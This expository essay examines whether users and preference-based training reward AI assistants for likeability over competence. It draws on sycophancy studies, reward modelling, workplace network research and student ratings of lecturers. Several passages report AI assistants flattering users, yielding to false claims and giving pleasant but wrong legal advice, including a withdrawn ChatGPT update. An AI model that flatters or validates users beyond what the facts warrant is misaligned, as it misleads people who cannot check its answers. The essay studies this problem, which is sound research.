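# Likeability and competence in how users judge and keep AI assistants

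## What does it mean for likeability to stand in for competence?

People often depend on work they cannot check. Patients rely on doctors, clients rely on lawyers, and many people now rely on AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) for answers about law, health and money. Because they cannot tell how good the work is, they judge by what they can see, and almost anyone can see whether a doctor, lawyer or assistant is pleasant to deal with. Psychologists and economists studied this kind of judgement long before chatbots existed. AI assistants add a new problem because the companies that build them record what users like and use those records for training, so users' mistakes in judgement can end up in the product.

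Suppose a tenant wants to leave her flat early and pastes a clause from the lease into two assistants. The first thanks her for such a clear question, agrees that the clause looks unfair, and wrongly tells her that a month's notice will do. The second correctly replies, in two flat sentences, that the clause holds her to the end of the term and that she will owe the rent until then. She has no legal training, both answers are fluent, and nothing on the screen shows which one is wrong. If she goes with the first, its pleasantness probably influenced her choice, but how?

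Her position is common. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, collected 153 accounts posted on Reddit by people who had used a chatbot for their own legal matters. Only 17.3% of the accounts mention an independent check, such as a second model, an authoritative source or a professional, though some of the other posters may have checked without saying so. In about a fifth of the threads, the poster shared the advice with other Reddit users early enough for their comments to affect what the poster did. Owens and colleagues conclude that people mostly acted on the advice because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them, since they lacked the expertise to judge whether it was correct.

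Complexity, like reassurance, may stand in for quality. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. The model's text was also much more complex (72 against 57 on a standard index), which may explain their preference.

Three claims about cases like the tenant's are easy to confuse: that people enjoy agreeable assistants, that they mistake agreeableness for competence, and that companies' measurements pass this mistake on to the models. Each could be true without the next, so each needs its own evidence.

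### The terms

Likeability is how pleasant an evaluator finds a person or assistant to deal with. Competence is how well the person or assistant does the task, measured by something other than the evaluator's impression, such as how a court would read a lease or whether a program runs. Accuracy, the share of an assistant's checkable statements or answers that are correct, is only one part of competence, because an assistant can write nothing false about a lease and still overlook an important clause.

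Warmth is friendliness and care in tone, while agreeableness is the tendency to side with the user and avoid contradiction. They often occur together, but an assistant can disagree warmly ("I can see why you want to go, and I'm sorry, but this clause does hold you for the full year") or flatter coldly ("Correct. Your reading is better than most lawyers'"). Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant. The second reply is therefore sycophantic if the user's reading is wrong, but warmly telling a user that she is right is not sycophantic when she is right.

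That definition depends heavily on the word "warrant". Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure unwarranted praise by estimating how much praise a contribution deserves, given its quality and the user's expected ability, and counting only the excess. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum but is too much for an engineer who has solved the same one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) sets a stricter test for agreement. The model must repeat a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when the question is asked neutrally, which rules out ignorance. By that test, the tenant's first assistant may not be sycophantic. It may simply not know the law, which would leave her no better off.

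Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that they use the term for everything from giving in on a fact to softening criticism. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark and the least on another, because the first measures giving way to factual rebuttals and the second measures validation and indirectness in personal advice. Of the 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they were split over whether a comforting tone or avoiding criticism counts as sycophancy.

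If a study makes a chatbot friendlier and more compliant at once, readers can't tell which change affected users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by giving its agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately with 224 participants and found a difference that a single "sycophancy" variable would have hidden. A chatbot that complimented users and also shifted its stance towards theirs lost trust, while one that shifted its stance in a neutral tone gained it.

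### Taste, inference and gate

Liking can affect a choice in at least three ways. To tell them apart, suppose the warm assistant gets 70% of lease questions right and the plain one gets 90%.

Liking can work as a *taste*. The tenant knows that she enjoys the warm assistant and that it is wrong more often than the plain one. She may still prefer it, much as people go back to a café with nice staff and average coffee. This is a trade rather than a mistake, as long as she has the two accuracy figures, 70 and 90, roughly right. If liking is only a taste, tone should not affect her estimate of accuracy, and showing her the two figures should change nothing. She should also be less willing to accept errors as the stakes rise, and use the plain assistant for the lease even if she keeps the warm one for chat.

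Liking can also work as an *inference*, in which the tenant takes warmth as a sign of skill and comes to believe that the friendly assistant is the 90% one. Likeability then stands in for competence in the full sense. If she is making this inference, tone will shift her ratings of correctness and her readiness to act without checking. The shift will be largest where she knows least, and most of it will disappear once she sees which answer was right. Using the cue would be reasonable if pleasant advisers were better on average, but it misleads her to the extent that she overestimates the link.

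Or liking can work as a *gate*. The tenant consults only assistants she can stand, and among those she weighs skill quite sensibly. The plain assistant then loses without her ever reading its answer. Under a gate, making a disliked assistant more accurate gains it nothing, while the same improvement in a liked one pays off in full. Put both answers in front of her and the effect of liking should vanish, because she is already past the gate. (Organisational researchers have looked for this pattern in how employees choose whom to work with.)

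Psychologists have studied the inference route most closely. They call it the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait influences judgements of unrelated traits. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two short interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who was friendly in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the friendly version found his looks appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. A separate group who watched the tapes without sound rated his looks almost the same in both, so his appearance on screen had not changed. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo, in which people fill in traits they know little about, from a strong one, which alters their view of traits they can observe directly. They argued that they had found the strong one. The tenant's case requires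 only the weak one, because she can't tell whether the answer is correct.

*When You're Hot, You're Hot!* bears more directly on skill than ratings of the instructor's looks do. People who believed a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher than did people who believed he was cold.

The evidence for a halo with chatbots is suggestive but, so far, messier. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 participants talk to a chatbot instructed to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and, independently, of competence. On seven-point scales, going from the lowest to the highest competence raised perceived usefulness by about 3 points and trust by 2.3. The same step in warmth raised them by about 0.5 and 0.6. So warmth did affect perceived usefulness, but competence mattered far more. However, users presumably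 find it easier to spot a chatbot instructed to seem incapable than one that confidently misreads a lease, so the comparison probably overstates how well they judge competence in practice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes earlier work closer to the tenant's case, in which warmth nudged people to accept an AI's answers when uncertainty was high.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people who had read a chatbot's conversations whether it could be a friend and, separately, whether one could count on it to get the job done. Readers who found the chatbot enthusiastic tended to rate it higher on both (correlations of about 0.3), while those who found it fawning tended to rate it lower on both. Uncritical agreement was related to neither rating. The two ratings rose and fell together, as they would with a halo effect, but Nisbett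 and Wilson warned against inferring a halo from such correlations, because the two qualities may really go together in what people are rating.

Asking users why they chose as they did doesn't help much either. Most of the students in the 1977 experiment denied that liking the instructor had affected their other ratings, and those who saw the cold version believed instead that his accent and manner had made them dislike him. Users who say they simply like an assistant may likewise be inferring that it is competent without noticing. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, at least asked about respect, satisfaction and trustworthiness separately. Participants rated an assistant instructed to put accuracy above agreement lower than the unmodified model on all three. The lower satisfaction could be purely a matter of taste, while the lower trust looks more like an inference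 about competence, although "trust" is a loose enough word to cover both.

### Answers that users can judge before, after or never

Tone can most influence a user's judgment of competence when the user has little else to go on. Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which the buyer can judge only after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them, with repairs as the typical example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that a driver whose car runs again with a new engine cannot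 tell whether an adjustment would have been enough. Some experts exploit this. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a field experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some.

Assistants produce all three kinds of good. A birthday verse or a more polite version of an email is a search good, because the user can judge it by reading it. A recipe or a fix for a dead printer is an experience good. Both kinds are checkable output, meaning that the user can establish with reasonable effort whether the answer is correct, before or soon after relying on it. Advice on what a lease means is mostly a credence good. If no dispute arises, the tenant never learns whether the advice was sound, and if she settles with the landlord, she never learns what a court would have decided. Much medical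 reassurance is also a credence good, as are summaries of books the user won't read and advice on whether to leave a partner. Code is only partly checkable, because the user can see that the program runs but usually can't see whether it is secure.

Which category an answer falls into depends on the user as much as on the task. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a treatment is necessary. Similarly, a property lawyer could judge the assistant's answer by inspecting it.

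They also list conditions under which a market keeps its experts honest. One is that customers can either verify what they received or rely on a liability rule that protects them against poor service. The tenant can't verify the advice and has no such protection. A lawyer can be held liable for bad advice, but Owens and colleagues point out that a chatbot's user makes the decision and bears the risk.

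Some evidence suggests that flattery is more common where answers are hard to check. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of responses by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral reasoning, compared with 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry. Their test does not show why, and moral discussion may simply invite compliments.

### How a user's judgement reaches the model

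Companies collect users' opinions in several ways. The simplest is a rating of a single answer, such as a thumbs-up. Another is the paired comparison, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and votes for one. Both are forms of user approval, meaning any sign that a user liked a response.

Companies can't ask a person about every answer a model produces in training, so they build a reward model: a second model that learns from past votes to predict which responses people will prefer. It gives each answer a single score, r. The usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry formula, which also serves to rank players from the results of their matches:

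P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When answers A and B have equal scores, A wins half the votes. A lead of 1 gives A about 73% of the votes, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

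The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, not the reasons for the votes. Suppose a voter's private score for an answer is the sum of how correct it looks, c, and how pleasant it is to read, p. The vote then depends on (cA + pA) − (cB + pB). If the warm, wrong answer about the lease wins 73% of the votes, its lead is 1, whether voters enjoyed it more (a difference in p) or believed it more (a difference in c). These two cases can't be distinguished from such votes alone, however many there are, so the assistant learns the same thing in both.

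User votes are seldom the only signal used to train an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, describes a weighted mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. How much users' liking shapes the model depends on those weights.

Companies also use user behaviour to decide what to release. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives users one of two or more versions and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference in behaviour must come from the version itself. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among the things it compares. A common measure of use is retention, the share of users who come back within a set period. If 1,000 people try a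 version on Monday and 620 return within seven days, its seven-day retention is 62%.

If likeability determines whether people use an assistant at all, that effect is hard to see in paired votes, because the comparison screen shows voters both answers even if they would never have opened the plain assistant on their own. The effect can show up in retention. If a tenant finds an assistant curt and never returns, that counts as a loss for that version, even if it read her lease correctly.

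## Do people choose coworkers they like or coworkers who are good at the job?

When employees get stuck, they usually have some choice about which colleague to ask for help. Organisational researchers have mapped those choices across whole companies and found that employees care a great deal about competence, but mainly in colleagues they already like. This is the result that matters most for AI assistants, but it is missing from the popular version of the findings, which is that people prefer a lovable fool to a competent jerk.

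### What managers say and whom employees ask

The labels "competent jerk" and "lovable fool" come from *Competent Jerks, Lovable Fools, and the Formation of Social Networks* (Casciaro and Lobo, 2005), an article for managers in Harvard Business Review. Casciaro and Lobo asked employees how often they dealt with each colleague about work, how much they liked each one, and how well each one did the job. The ratings of likeability and competence together give four types. The competent jerk knows a lot but is unpleasant to deal with, and the lovable fool knows little but is pleasant. The lovable star has both qualities and the incompetent jerk has neither. Everybody wanted to work with the stars and nobody wanted to work with the incompetent jerks, so the interesting choice was between the competent jerk and the lovable fool.

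Accounts differ on how many organisations the study covered. The Economist's *Wise Enough to Play the Fool?* (2005) gives more than 10,000 work relationships at five organisations. The magazine's own summary, as quoted by the Australian news site Crikey, also gives five, but the article itself mentions four. The 10,000 figure is smaller than it sounds. If a relationship means one person's view of another, a single firm of 100 people contains 9,900 of them.

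Most of the managers Casciaro and Lobo asked said that competence came first. One chief information officer claimed to be able to get over disliking a capable colleague but not to train an incapable one. Yet liking counted for more than competence in whom employees actually worked with. A marketing manager suggested that choosing a likeable but incompetent colleague looks unprofessional, so people don't admit to it, perhaps even to themselves. That would fit the 1977 halo experiment, in which most students denied that liking had affected their ratings. However, the managers who gave their opinions, some of them on executive courses, were not necessarily the employees whose contacts Casciaro and Lobo counted, so the mismatch may partly reflect differences between the two groups.

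Casciaro and Lobo open their article by claiming that people who need help with a job will choose a congenial colleague over a more capable one. Amble (2005), in *Congeniality vs capability*, repeated the claim almost word for word, and it became the popular summary. Later in the article, Casciaro and Lobo claim more precisely that feelings are a "gating factor". If employees strongly dislike someone, that person's competence hardly matters, but they will look for every scrap of competence in someone they like. The article gives no figures for this, and the evidence came three years later in an academic paper.

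### Skill pays off for people whom others like

Casciaro and Lobo (2008), in *When Competence Is Irrelevant*, used data from an entrepreneurial computer company, the staff of an academic institution and a large information technology corporation. They predicted that the effect of competence would depend on the level of liking (an interaction).

Ratings like these are awkward to analyse because they aren't independent of each other. If Ana gives everyone 6 out of 7 for likeability, her 6 for Ben reveals little about Ben. If everyone gives Ben a 6, Ana's 6 reveals little about how the two of them get on. Models of interpersonal perception therefore split each rating into parts:

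Ana's rating of Ben = overall average + Ana's generosity as a rater + Ben's general popularity + whatever is particular to the two of them

Casciaro and Lobo combined this idea with hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate everyone's tendencies together, pull extreme estimates based on little data towards the average, and give each result as a range of values with their probabilities. The prediction held in all three organisations. People choosing a work partner gave more weight to competence when they liked the person, and almost none when they disliked them.

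Some invented numbers show why the interaction matters. Suppose these are the chances that an employee asks a given colleague for help in a given month:

| Colleague | If skill counts equally in everyone | If liking is a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked, weak at the job | 5% | 4% |
| Disliked, good at the job | 15% | 5% |
| Liked, weak at the job | 40% | 20% |
| Liked, good at the job | 50% | 50% |

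The lovable fool beats the competent jerk in both columns (40% against 15% in the first, 20% against 5% in the second), so comparing those two types doesn't distinguish the patterns. The columns differ in how much a colleague gains by being good at the job. In the first, everyone gains ten points. In the second, a disliked colleague gains one point and a liked one gains thirty, which is the kind of pattern Casciaro and Lobo found.

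The popular summary is true of one comparison and misleading about the rest. Employees who follow the pattern in the second column mostly ask colleagues who are both likeable and good at the job. Among colleagues they like, they choose the competent ones far more often than the incompetent ones. If they dislike a colleague, they don't get as far as considering his skill.

Casciaro and Lobo concluded that competence may be irrelevant even without outright dislike, because people seem to need to actively like a colleague before seeking them out. People may therefore also pass over an expert they feel neutral about.

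As the 2005 article describes it, the study measured competence by colleagues' opinions of how well someone worked, not by a test of the work. If employees overrated the people they liked, some of what looks like choosing by skill within the liked group is really the halo effect.

The other reason is that employees could produce the same interaction without a gate, by working out how much help they would get. Suppose a competent jerk knows 90 useful things and passes on a tenth of them, while a liked colleague knows 50 and passes on four-fifths. The jerk supplies 9 and the liked colleague 40. If each learns ten more things, the jerk supplies one more and the liked colleague eight more. Extra competence in the jerk adds little because he shares so little of what he knows. Casciaro and Lobo give sensible reasons of this kind for avoiding him. It is hard to get information out of him or ask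 him follow-up questions, and learning from him means revealing one's ignorance to someone who may tell others. But they also describe people who don't want to put up with his manner, or who would hate to give him the satisfaction. It is hard to tell from their network data how much each motive contributes.

Some employees do ask difficult colleagues for help. For *Dissonant Ties in Intraorganizational Networks*, Brennecke asked 171 aerospace engineers at a large manufacturing firm whom they went to for creative problem-solving (a question she took from the 2008 paper) and whom they found difficult to work with. In 50 cases, an engineer named the same person in both answers. Engineers sought help in 5.7% of the 29,070 possible pairs of asker and helper and reported difficulty in 1.4%, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 23 pairs. In Brennecke's own model, the overlap was also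 greater than chance would produce, after allowing for factors such as rank, department and who reported to whom.

Supervisors were more likely to name an engineer as effective if that engineer sought out difficult colleagues, although good engineers may be more willing to do this. One interviewee described a veteran who refused to sign off on proposals until people had thought of something better. The interviewee believed that people's solutions improved as a result. Other interviewees left such conversations frustrated or exhausted.

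Brennecke notes that finding a coworker difficult is a judgement, while dislike is a feeling. One of her engineers swears at a difficult colleague, gets a huge amount of work out of him, and doesn't seem to dislike him much. Her results therefore limit the 2008 finding more than they contradict it. They suggest that an unpleasant manner doesn't always stop people from choosing a competent coworker, at least when their jobs depend on solving the problem.

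Dislike may also affect whom people approach more than how they rate their colleagues. Greenberg, Liu and ten Brinke (2024) argue that norms of professionalism often keep dislike out of evaluations, and that only "brokers", who link colleagues with no other connection to each other, mark down the peers they dislike. They tested this account in a field study and an experiment. If they are right, an employee could give a competent jerk a fair appraisal and still never approach him.

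### Which comes first, liking or usefulness?

A one-time survey can't show whether employees seek out people they like or come to like the people who help them. In *Affective Primacy in Intraorganizational Task Networks*, Casciaro and Lobo (2015) therefore followed the whole network of one small organisation for three years. They measured how good employees felt when dealing with each colleague and, separately, how much employees thought each relationship helped with their assigned tasks.

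Good feelings about a colleague influenced later judgements of that colleague's usefulness. They also led people to start working together in ways that neither perceived usefulness nor the organisation's formal structure explained. The first effect would be expected if people infer competence from liking. The second looks more like a preference for likeable colleagues, or a minimum level of liking that people require before working with someone, so liking may affect these choices in more than one way in the same office. The first effect needn't involve a mistake, because people probably talk more with colleagues they enjoy and may really get more out of them. Testing this would require a measure of usefulness that didn't depend on the employee's opinion.

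People formed working ties mainly because they felt excited, or energised, by someone, and much less because they found that person pleasant. If the same is true of assistants, one that is only polite may gain less than one that makes users feel lively and capable.

### When people pick the competent jerk

Belmi and Pfeffer (2018), in *The effect of economic consequences on social judgment and choice*, suspect that much of the research on warmth exaggerates its importance because participants have nothing to lose by choosing the nicer person. In three studies with a total of 993 people, they tested what happens when a person's pay depends partly on how others perform.

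The first study surveyed adults in real work groups. Those whose rewards depended more on their group thought about potential colleagues in a more calculating way, and people who thought this way tended to value competence over sociability. The other two studies were experiments, and *When People Would Rather Work with Competent Jerks Than Likable Fools* (Andrews, 2018) gives the figures. In one, 443 working adults imagined that they were investment bankers choosing between job applicants. Overall, 77% preferred a "highly competent" applicant who was not very warm or sociable to a very sociable one who was not very competent. The share was 83% among those asked to imagine that their pay depended partly on the team, and 71% among those asked to imagine that it depended only on their own work.

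In the other, more realistic experiment, Stanford students believed they would spend a good deal of time with a partner over five weeks of paid lab sessions. With shared pay, 72% chose competence over sociability, compared with 41% without it. That difference was 31 percentage points, compared with 12 in the imagined bank.

Most students preferred pleasant company when it was free, and most gave it up when it might cost them money, as we would expect if the preference were a matter of taste.

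Stakes probably don't explain the whole disagreement with the network studies. The employees in those studies had real work to finish, and Belmi and Pfeffer cite the 2008 paper as an exception to their complaint about choices without consequences. I think the set-up is a more likely explanation.

Belmi and Pfeffer told their participants who was competent and who wasn't, so the participants didn't have to work it out. The participants had also never spent time with the unsociable applicant, and reading that a stranger is "not very warm" is very different from disliking someone. Most importantly, the experimenters presented both candidates, so likeability could not act as a gate that kept either one out of consideration. The 77% in the bank scenario resembles what managers told Casciaro and Lobo they would do, and the network studies suggest that such stated preferences are a poor guide to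 whom people approach at work.

Matej Hrkalovic, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the task instead of the pay in *Task affordances affect partner preferences*. They recruited 1,021 people for four studies and analysed data from 897. Some participants faced a puzzle task, in which two partners pooled their money and kept all of it only if both solved a problem. Others faced a trust task, in which each partner could give money to the other and every gift grew by a fifth. The pair earned the most if both gave everything, but each partner could earn more by keeping their own money while receiving the other's.

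In one study, participants named the most important trait in a partner. For the puzzle task, 59.6% named competence and 8.3% trustworthiness. For the trust task, 50% named trustworthiness and 16.4% competence. Only 2.8% in the puzzle task and 12.1% in the trust task picked "agreeable, interpersonally warm". When participants then chose between described partners, perceived competence but not perceived trustworthiness predicted their choices in the puzzle task, and the reverse was true in the trust task. In the last study, which used descriptions of real people, participants earned more in the puzzle task with partners they had accepted (5.10 units on average) than with those they had turned down (1.49).

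These results help explain why psychologists often report that warmth matters more than competence. Many of them count trustworthiness as part of warmth. It makes sense to care about honesty before skill when a partner can rob you, but this doesn't show that people put friendliness before skill. The studies also share a weakness with the bank scenario, because the descriptions made each person's qualities obvious. Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's stated preferences predicted which friends they chose from written profiles, but predicted their choices less well once they had met the candidates.

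In *Humility and Competence*, Teoh and Kriwangko (2022) asked 475 working adults about a real colleague they had recently done a project with. They used humility in place of likeability, so their four types are humble stars, humble fools, competent jerks and incompetent jerks. Participants liked humble fools more than competent jerks as people (5.15 against 4.66 on a seven-point scale) but reported cooperating more with the competent jerks (5.14 against 4.87).

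The survey averages even seem to contradict the idea that people must like a colleague before competence counts. Among humble colleagues, the competent ones got 0.74 points more cooperation than the others. Among the jerks, the gap was 1.28, so competence apparently mattered more in people who lacked humility. However, the "competent jerks" scored above the midpoint for personal likeability, so participants mostly liked them well enough. Participants also described only people they had already worked with, so colleagues they had avoided altogether could not appear in the data. The results are consistent with people cooperating according to skill once they are working together, but they provide little evidence about whom people ask to work with them in the first place.

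### Does liking help the work?

If people do better work with colleagues they like, choosing colleagues by likeability is partly choosing by results. Office networks are a bad place to test this, because employees pick their own partners. INSEAD Knowledge's *How the Afterglow of Victory Boosts Future Performance*, written by one of the researchers, describes 1,790 operations to remove gastrointestinal tumours at a German hospital, each performed by two surgeons whom management had paired. The hospital's twenty or so surgeons reported how relaxed, excited, alert, nervous or tense they felt when working with each colleague. The researchers compared those feelings with how long the operations took, after adjusting for the type of operation. Shorter operations generally have fewer complications than longer ones of the same complexity.

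In Witten/Herdecke University's *Surgeons operate most quickly when they feel little interpersonal tension*, pairs of surgeons were slower if at least one felt tense with the other, but positive feelings made no detectable difference. Many of the scholars who heard about the project beforehand had predicted that positive feelings would help. The likely explanation is that tense surgeons hold back in what they say to each other when they need to coordinate closely. Pairs who had shared at least one operation that went extremely well reported less tension, so good work can also produce good relations.

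This self-described exploratory study covers one hospital. Management's pairings weren't strictly random, and with so few surgeons, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from positive feelings. But if the result is right, employees have good reason to avoid a colleague who makes them tense and much less reason to seek out a delightful one. That would justify a low minimum standard for likeability, not the demand for active liking that Casciaro and Lobo found.

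Liking can help an organisation in ways that operating times wouldn't capture. Casciaro and Lobo describe a well-liked employee in an IT department who was less skilled than her colleagues but calmed angry users so that the others could fix the fault. The company laid her off and divided her job among more technical people, and a former colleague called the result a disaster. But they also quote a venture capitalist who watched a capable manager hire people he got on with. The team had a great time over beers, but its work suffered. Some of Brennecke's engineers valued their difficult colleagues for rejecting bad ideas, which friends may hesitate to do with each other.

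According to Chicago Booth's *Don't Be Blinded by Charm . . . a Caution on Hiring*, Steve Kaplan and Morten Sørensen found that interpersonal skills carry a different weight in the decision to hire a chief executive than in identifying the candidates. In earlier work on companies with buyout funding, execution skills were strongly associated with success. Kaplan says nobody knows whether boards are making a mistake or reasonably refusing to work with a jerk. He advises judging execution first and using likeability only to choose between the remaining candidates.

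### From colleagues to software

How much of this applies to an AI assistant depends on why employees avoid competent jerks. If they do so because jerks withhold what they know, the finding shouldn't apply, since a curt assistant can tell its user everything a charming one would. But it should apply fairly well if employees avoid jerks because they are unpleasant to deal with, since an assistant's manner can be unpleasant too.

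Several sensible reasons for preferring likeable colleagues don't apply to software. One of Brennecke's engineers explained that a bad exchange with someone senior might damage a junior's prospects, but asking a chatbot a stupid question doesn't affect anyone's chances of promotion. There is also little reciprocity. Casciaro and Lobo describe how people who like each other become more willing to help, and being nice to a colleague this week may lead to a favour next month, but being nice to an assistant creates no such obligation. Without these benefits, taste or mistaken inference must explain more of any remaining preference for likeable assistants.

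The surgeons' tension might have a counterpart with AI assistants, though only on the user's side. A user who finds an assistant brusque or condescending may leave out embarrassing details or skip a follow-up question, and then get a worse answer than the system could have given. In that case a bearable manner would improve the work, as it seems to in the operating theatre.

Users can also switch assistants in seconds, whereas Brennecke's engineers took problems to their own supervisors even when they found those supervisors difficult, and the surgeons operated with whomever the hospital chose. This ease could make users quicker to reject a capable but disliked assistant than office workers are to avoid such a colleague, because switching takes no effort and causes no awkwardness. It could equally help accuracy, since a user can put the same question to two assistants and compare the answers,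 but only if she is willing to open both.

High stakes should push users towards competence, as shared pay did for Belmi and Pfeffer's students, who knew which partner was competent. The tenant with the lease has at least as much reason to choose well, but she doesn't know which assistant is more competent, and the stakes don't make the right answer easier to recognise.

At work, how much people like a colleague tends eventually to reflect how well he does his job. Casciaro and Lobo mention the adored colleague who lets people down so often that they stop liking him. This can happen only if they notice his failures. A tenant may never notice that an AI assistant misread her lease, and may well use the same assistant for her next contract.

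## What do ratings measure when the rater cannot check the work?

A tenant who never learns that an assistant misread her lease can still give it five stars. For decades, universities and health insurers have collected ratings from people who also have trouble judging the work, and researchers have sometimes compared those ratings with a separate measure of its quality. The results are easier to interpret with a simple model of how a sensible rater behaves when she can judge quality only roughly.

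### How warmth can outweigh quality without fooling anyone

Suppose that advisers differ in true quality, Q, with a variance of 1, so that one unit of quality is one standard deviation. The rater can't see Q itself. She sees Q plus random noise of variance v, which is small for a birthday verse and large for advice about a lease. She sees the adviser's warmth, W, exactly. Her rating is her best estimate of quality plus t times warmth, where t is how much she enjoys warmth for its own sake:

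rating = (Q + noise)/(1 + v) + t × W

She divides by 1 + v because that is the total variance of her impressions, of which quality contributes 1 and noise contributes v. Dividing this way gives the best estimate if quality and noise both follow bell curves. An adviser who looks two units better than average gets an estimate of 1.6 when v is 0.25, but only 0.2 when v is 9, because the good impression is mostly noise. On average, one unit of true quality raises the rating by 1/(1 + v).

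If t is 0.3, a unit of warmth adds 0.3 to the rating whether v is 0.25 or 9. A unit of quality adds 0.8 at v = 0.25 but only 0.1 at v = 9, so a unit of warmth raises the rating as much as 0.375 units of quality in the first case and 3 units in the second. At v = 9, an adviser of average skill who is one unit warmer than average would get the same rating, on average, as an adviser of average warmth who is more skilled than 99.8% of the profession.

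This rater's ratings depend mostly on warmth because she sensibly puts little trust in her own impression of the work. She enjoys warmth exactly as much as before and doesn't think warm advisers are more skilled. So ratings can become only weakly related to competence even if people enjoy agreeable advisers without mistaking agreeableness for skill.

Now suppose the rater does believe warm people are more skilled, perhaps because of the halo effect, and puts the correlation at 0.5. Before looking at the work, she expects half a unit more quality from the adviser for each extra unit of warmth. She then adjusts that guess based on what she sees, but only slightly when what she sees is mostly noise.

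| Rater | Noise (v) | One unit of quality adds | One unit of warmth adds | One unit of warmth is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys warmth | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.375 units of quality |
| Enjoys warmth | 9 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 units of quality |
| Also believes warm people are more skilled | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.57 units of quality |
| Also believes warm people are more skilled | 9 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 9.9 units of quality |

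If a rater wrongly takes warmth as a sign of competence, her mistake does the most damage where she is least able to detect it. If she simply likes warmth, it adds the same 0.3 points to her rating whether the work is easy or hard to judge. A bonus for warmth that grows as the work gets harder to judge is therefore a sign that she is inferring competence from warmth.

Averaging ratings cancels raters' separate errors but not a taste they share, so collecting more ratings has limited benefit. Suppose that warmth also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality. At v = 9, the ratings of the earlier rater who merely enjoys warmth have a correlation of .23 with true quality. Averaging 20 such raters, each with independent noise, raises the correlation to .31, and averaging a million raises it to .32. If the raters had no taste for warmth, 20 of them would reach .83.

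### Lecturers

Universities usually ask students to rate their lecturers in the last weeks of a course, and many use the results in decisions about pay and promotion. The standard test of these ratings compares sections of the same course, which are separate groups of students taught by different lecturers with the same syllabus and final exam. If students learn more from the lecturers they rate highly, the sections that give the highest average ratings should also have the highest average exam scores.

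*Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (Cohen, 1981) combined 68 such comparisons and found an average correlation of .43 between instructor ratings and achievement. Defenders of student ratings cited that figure for decades.

Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that Cohen's correlation of .43 came largely from small studies. With only five sections, a correlation has to reach about .88 to be statistically significant. Because journals prefer to publish significant results, published small studies tend to report very large correlations. In their collection, one five-section study found a correlation of .89 and another found −.80, while the largest study, with 190 sections, found .04. Cohen had given a course with five sections the same weight as one with 75. When Uttl and colleagues corrected Cohen's data for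 the effect of small studies, the correlation fell to .27.

Uttl and colleagues then ran a new search, which produced 97 studies from 51 articles. The average correlation was .23 before the correction and .12 after it. Even .12 may be too high, because students in nearly all of these studies could choose their sections, and a section with many able students may both do well in the exam and rate its lecturer highly. Among the 34 studies that controlled for students' earlier knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was −.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −.17 to .07. They conclude that students don't learn more from highly rated lecturers.

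After the correction, students' ratings of a lecturer's skill and of how well the lecturer structured the course correlated with achievement at only .17 and .06, and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Cohen had reported correlations of .50 and .47 for these ratings, while ratings of rapport did not correlate reliably with achievement. Those results would have suggested that students can separate teaching quality from rapport if the form asks about each.

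Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, dealt better with differences between students. The US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random in its compulsory courses, and Carrell and West had records for 10,534 students. They concentrated on introductory calculus because its professors could not be lenient with their own students. Everyone sat the same exam, and a single professor marked each question for all the students. Every student also had to take later courses that built on calculus, such as physics and aeronautics, so Carrell and West could see how each calculus professor's students did in those too.

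Professors with higher ratings had students who did better in calculus but worse in later courses. Professors' ranks on how effectively they had helped students learn correlated .36 with their ranks by calculus results and −.31 with their ranks by later results. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings. The pattern was the same even for the question about how much students had learned. For each additional point a professor scored on it, students' calculus results were better by 0.59 of the standard deviation between professors and their later results were worse by 0.47, though the second figure is only weakly significant.

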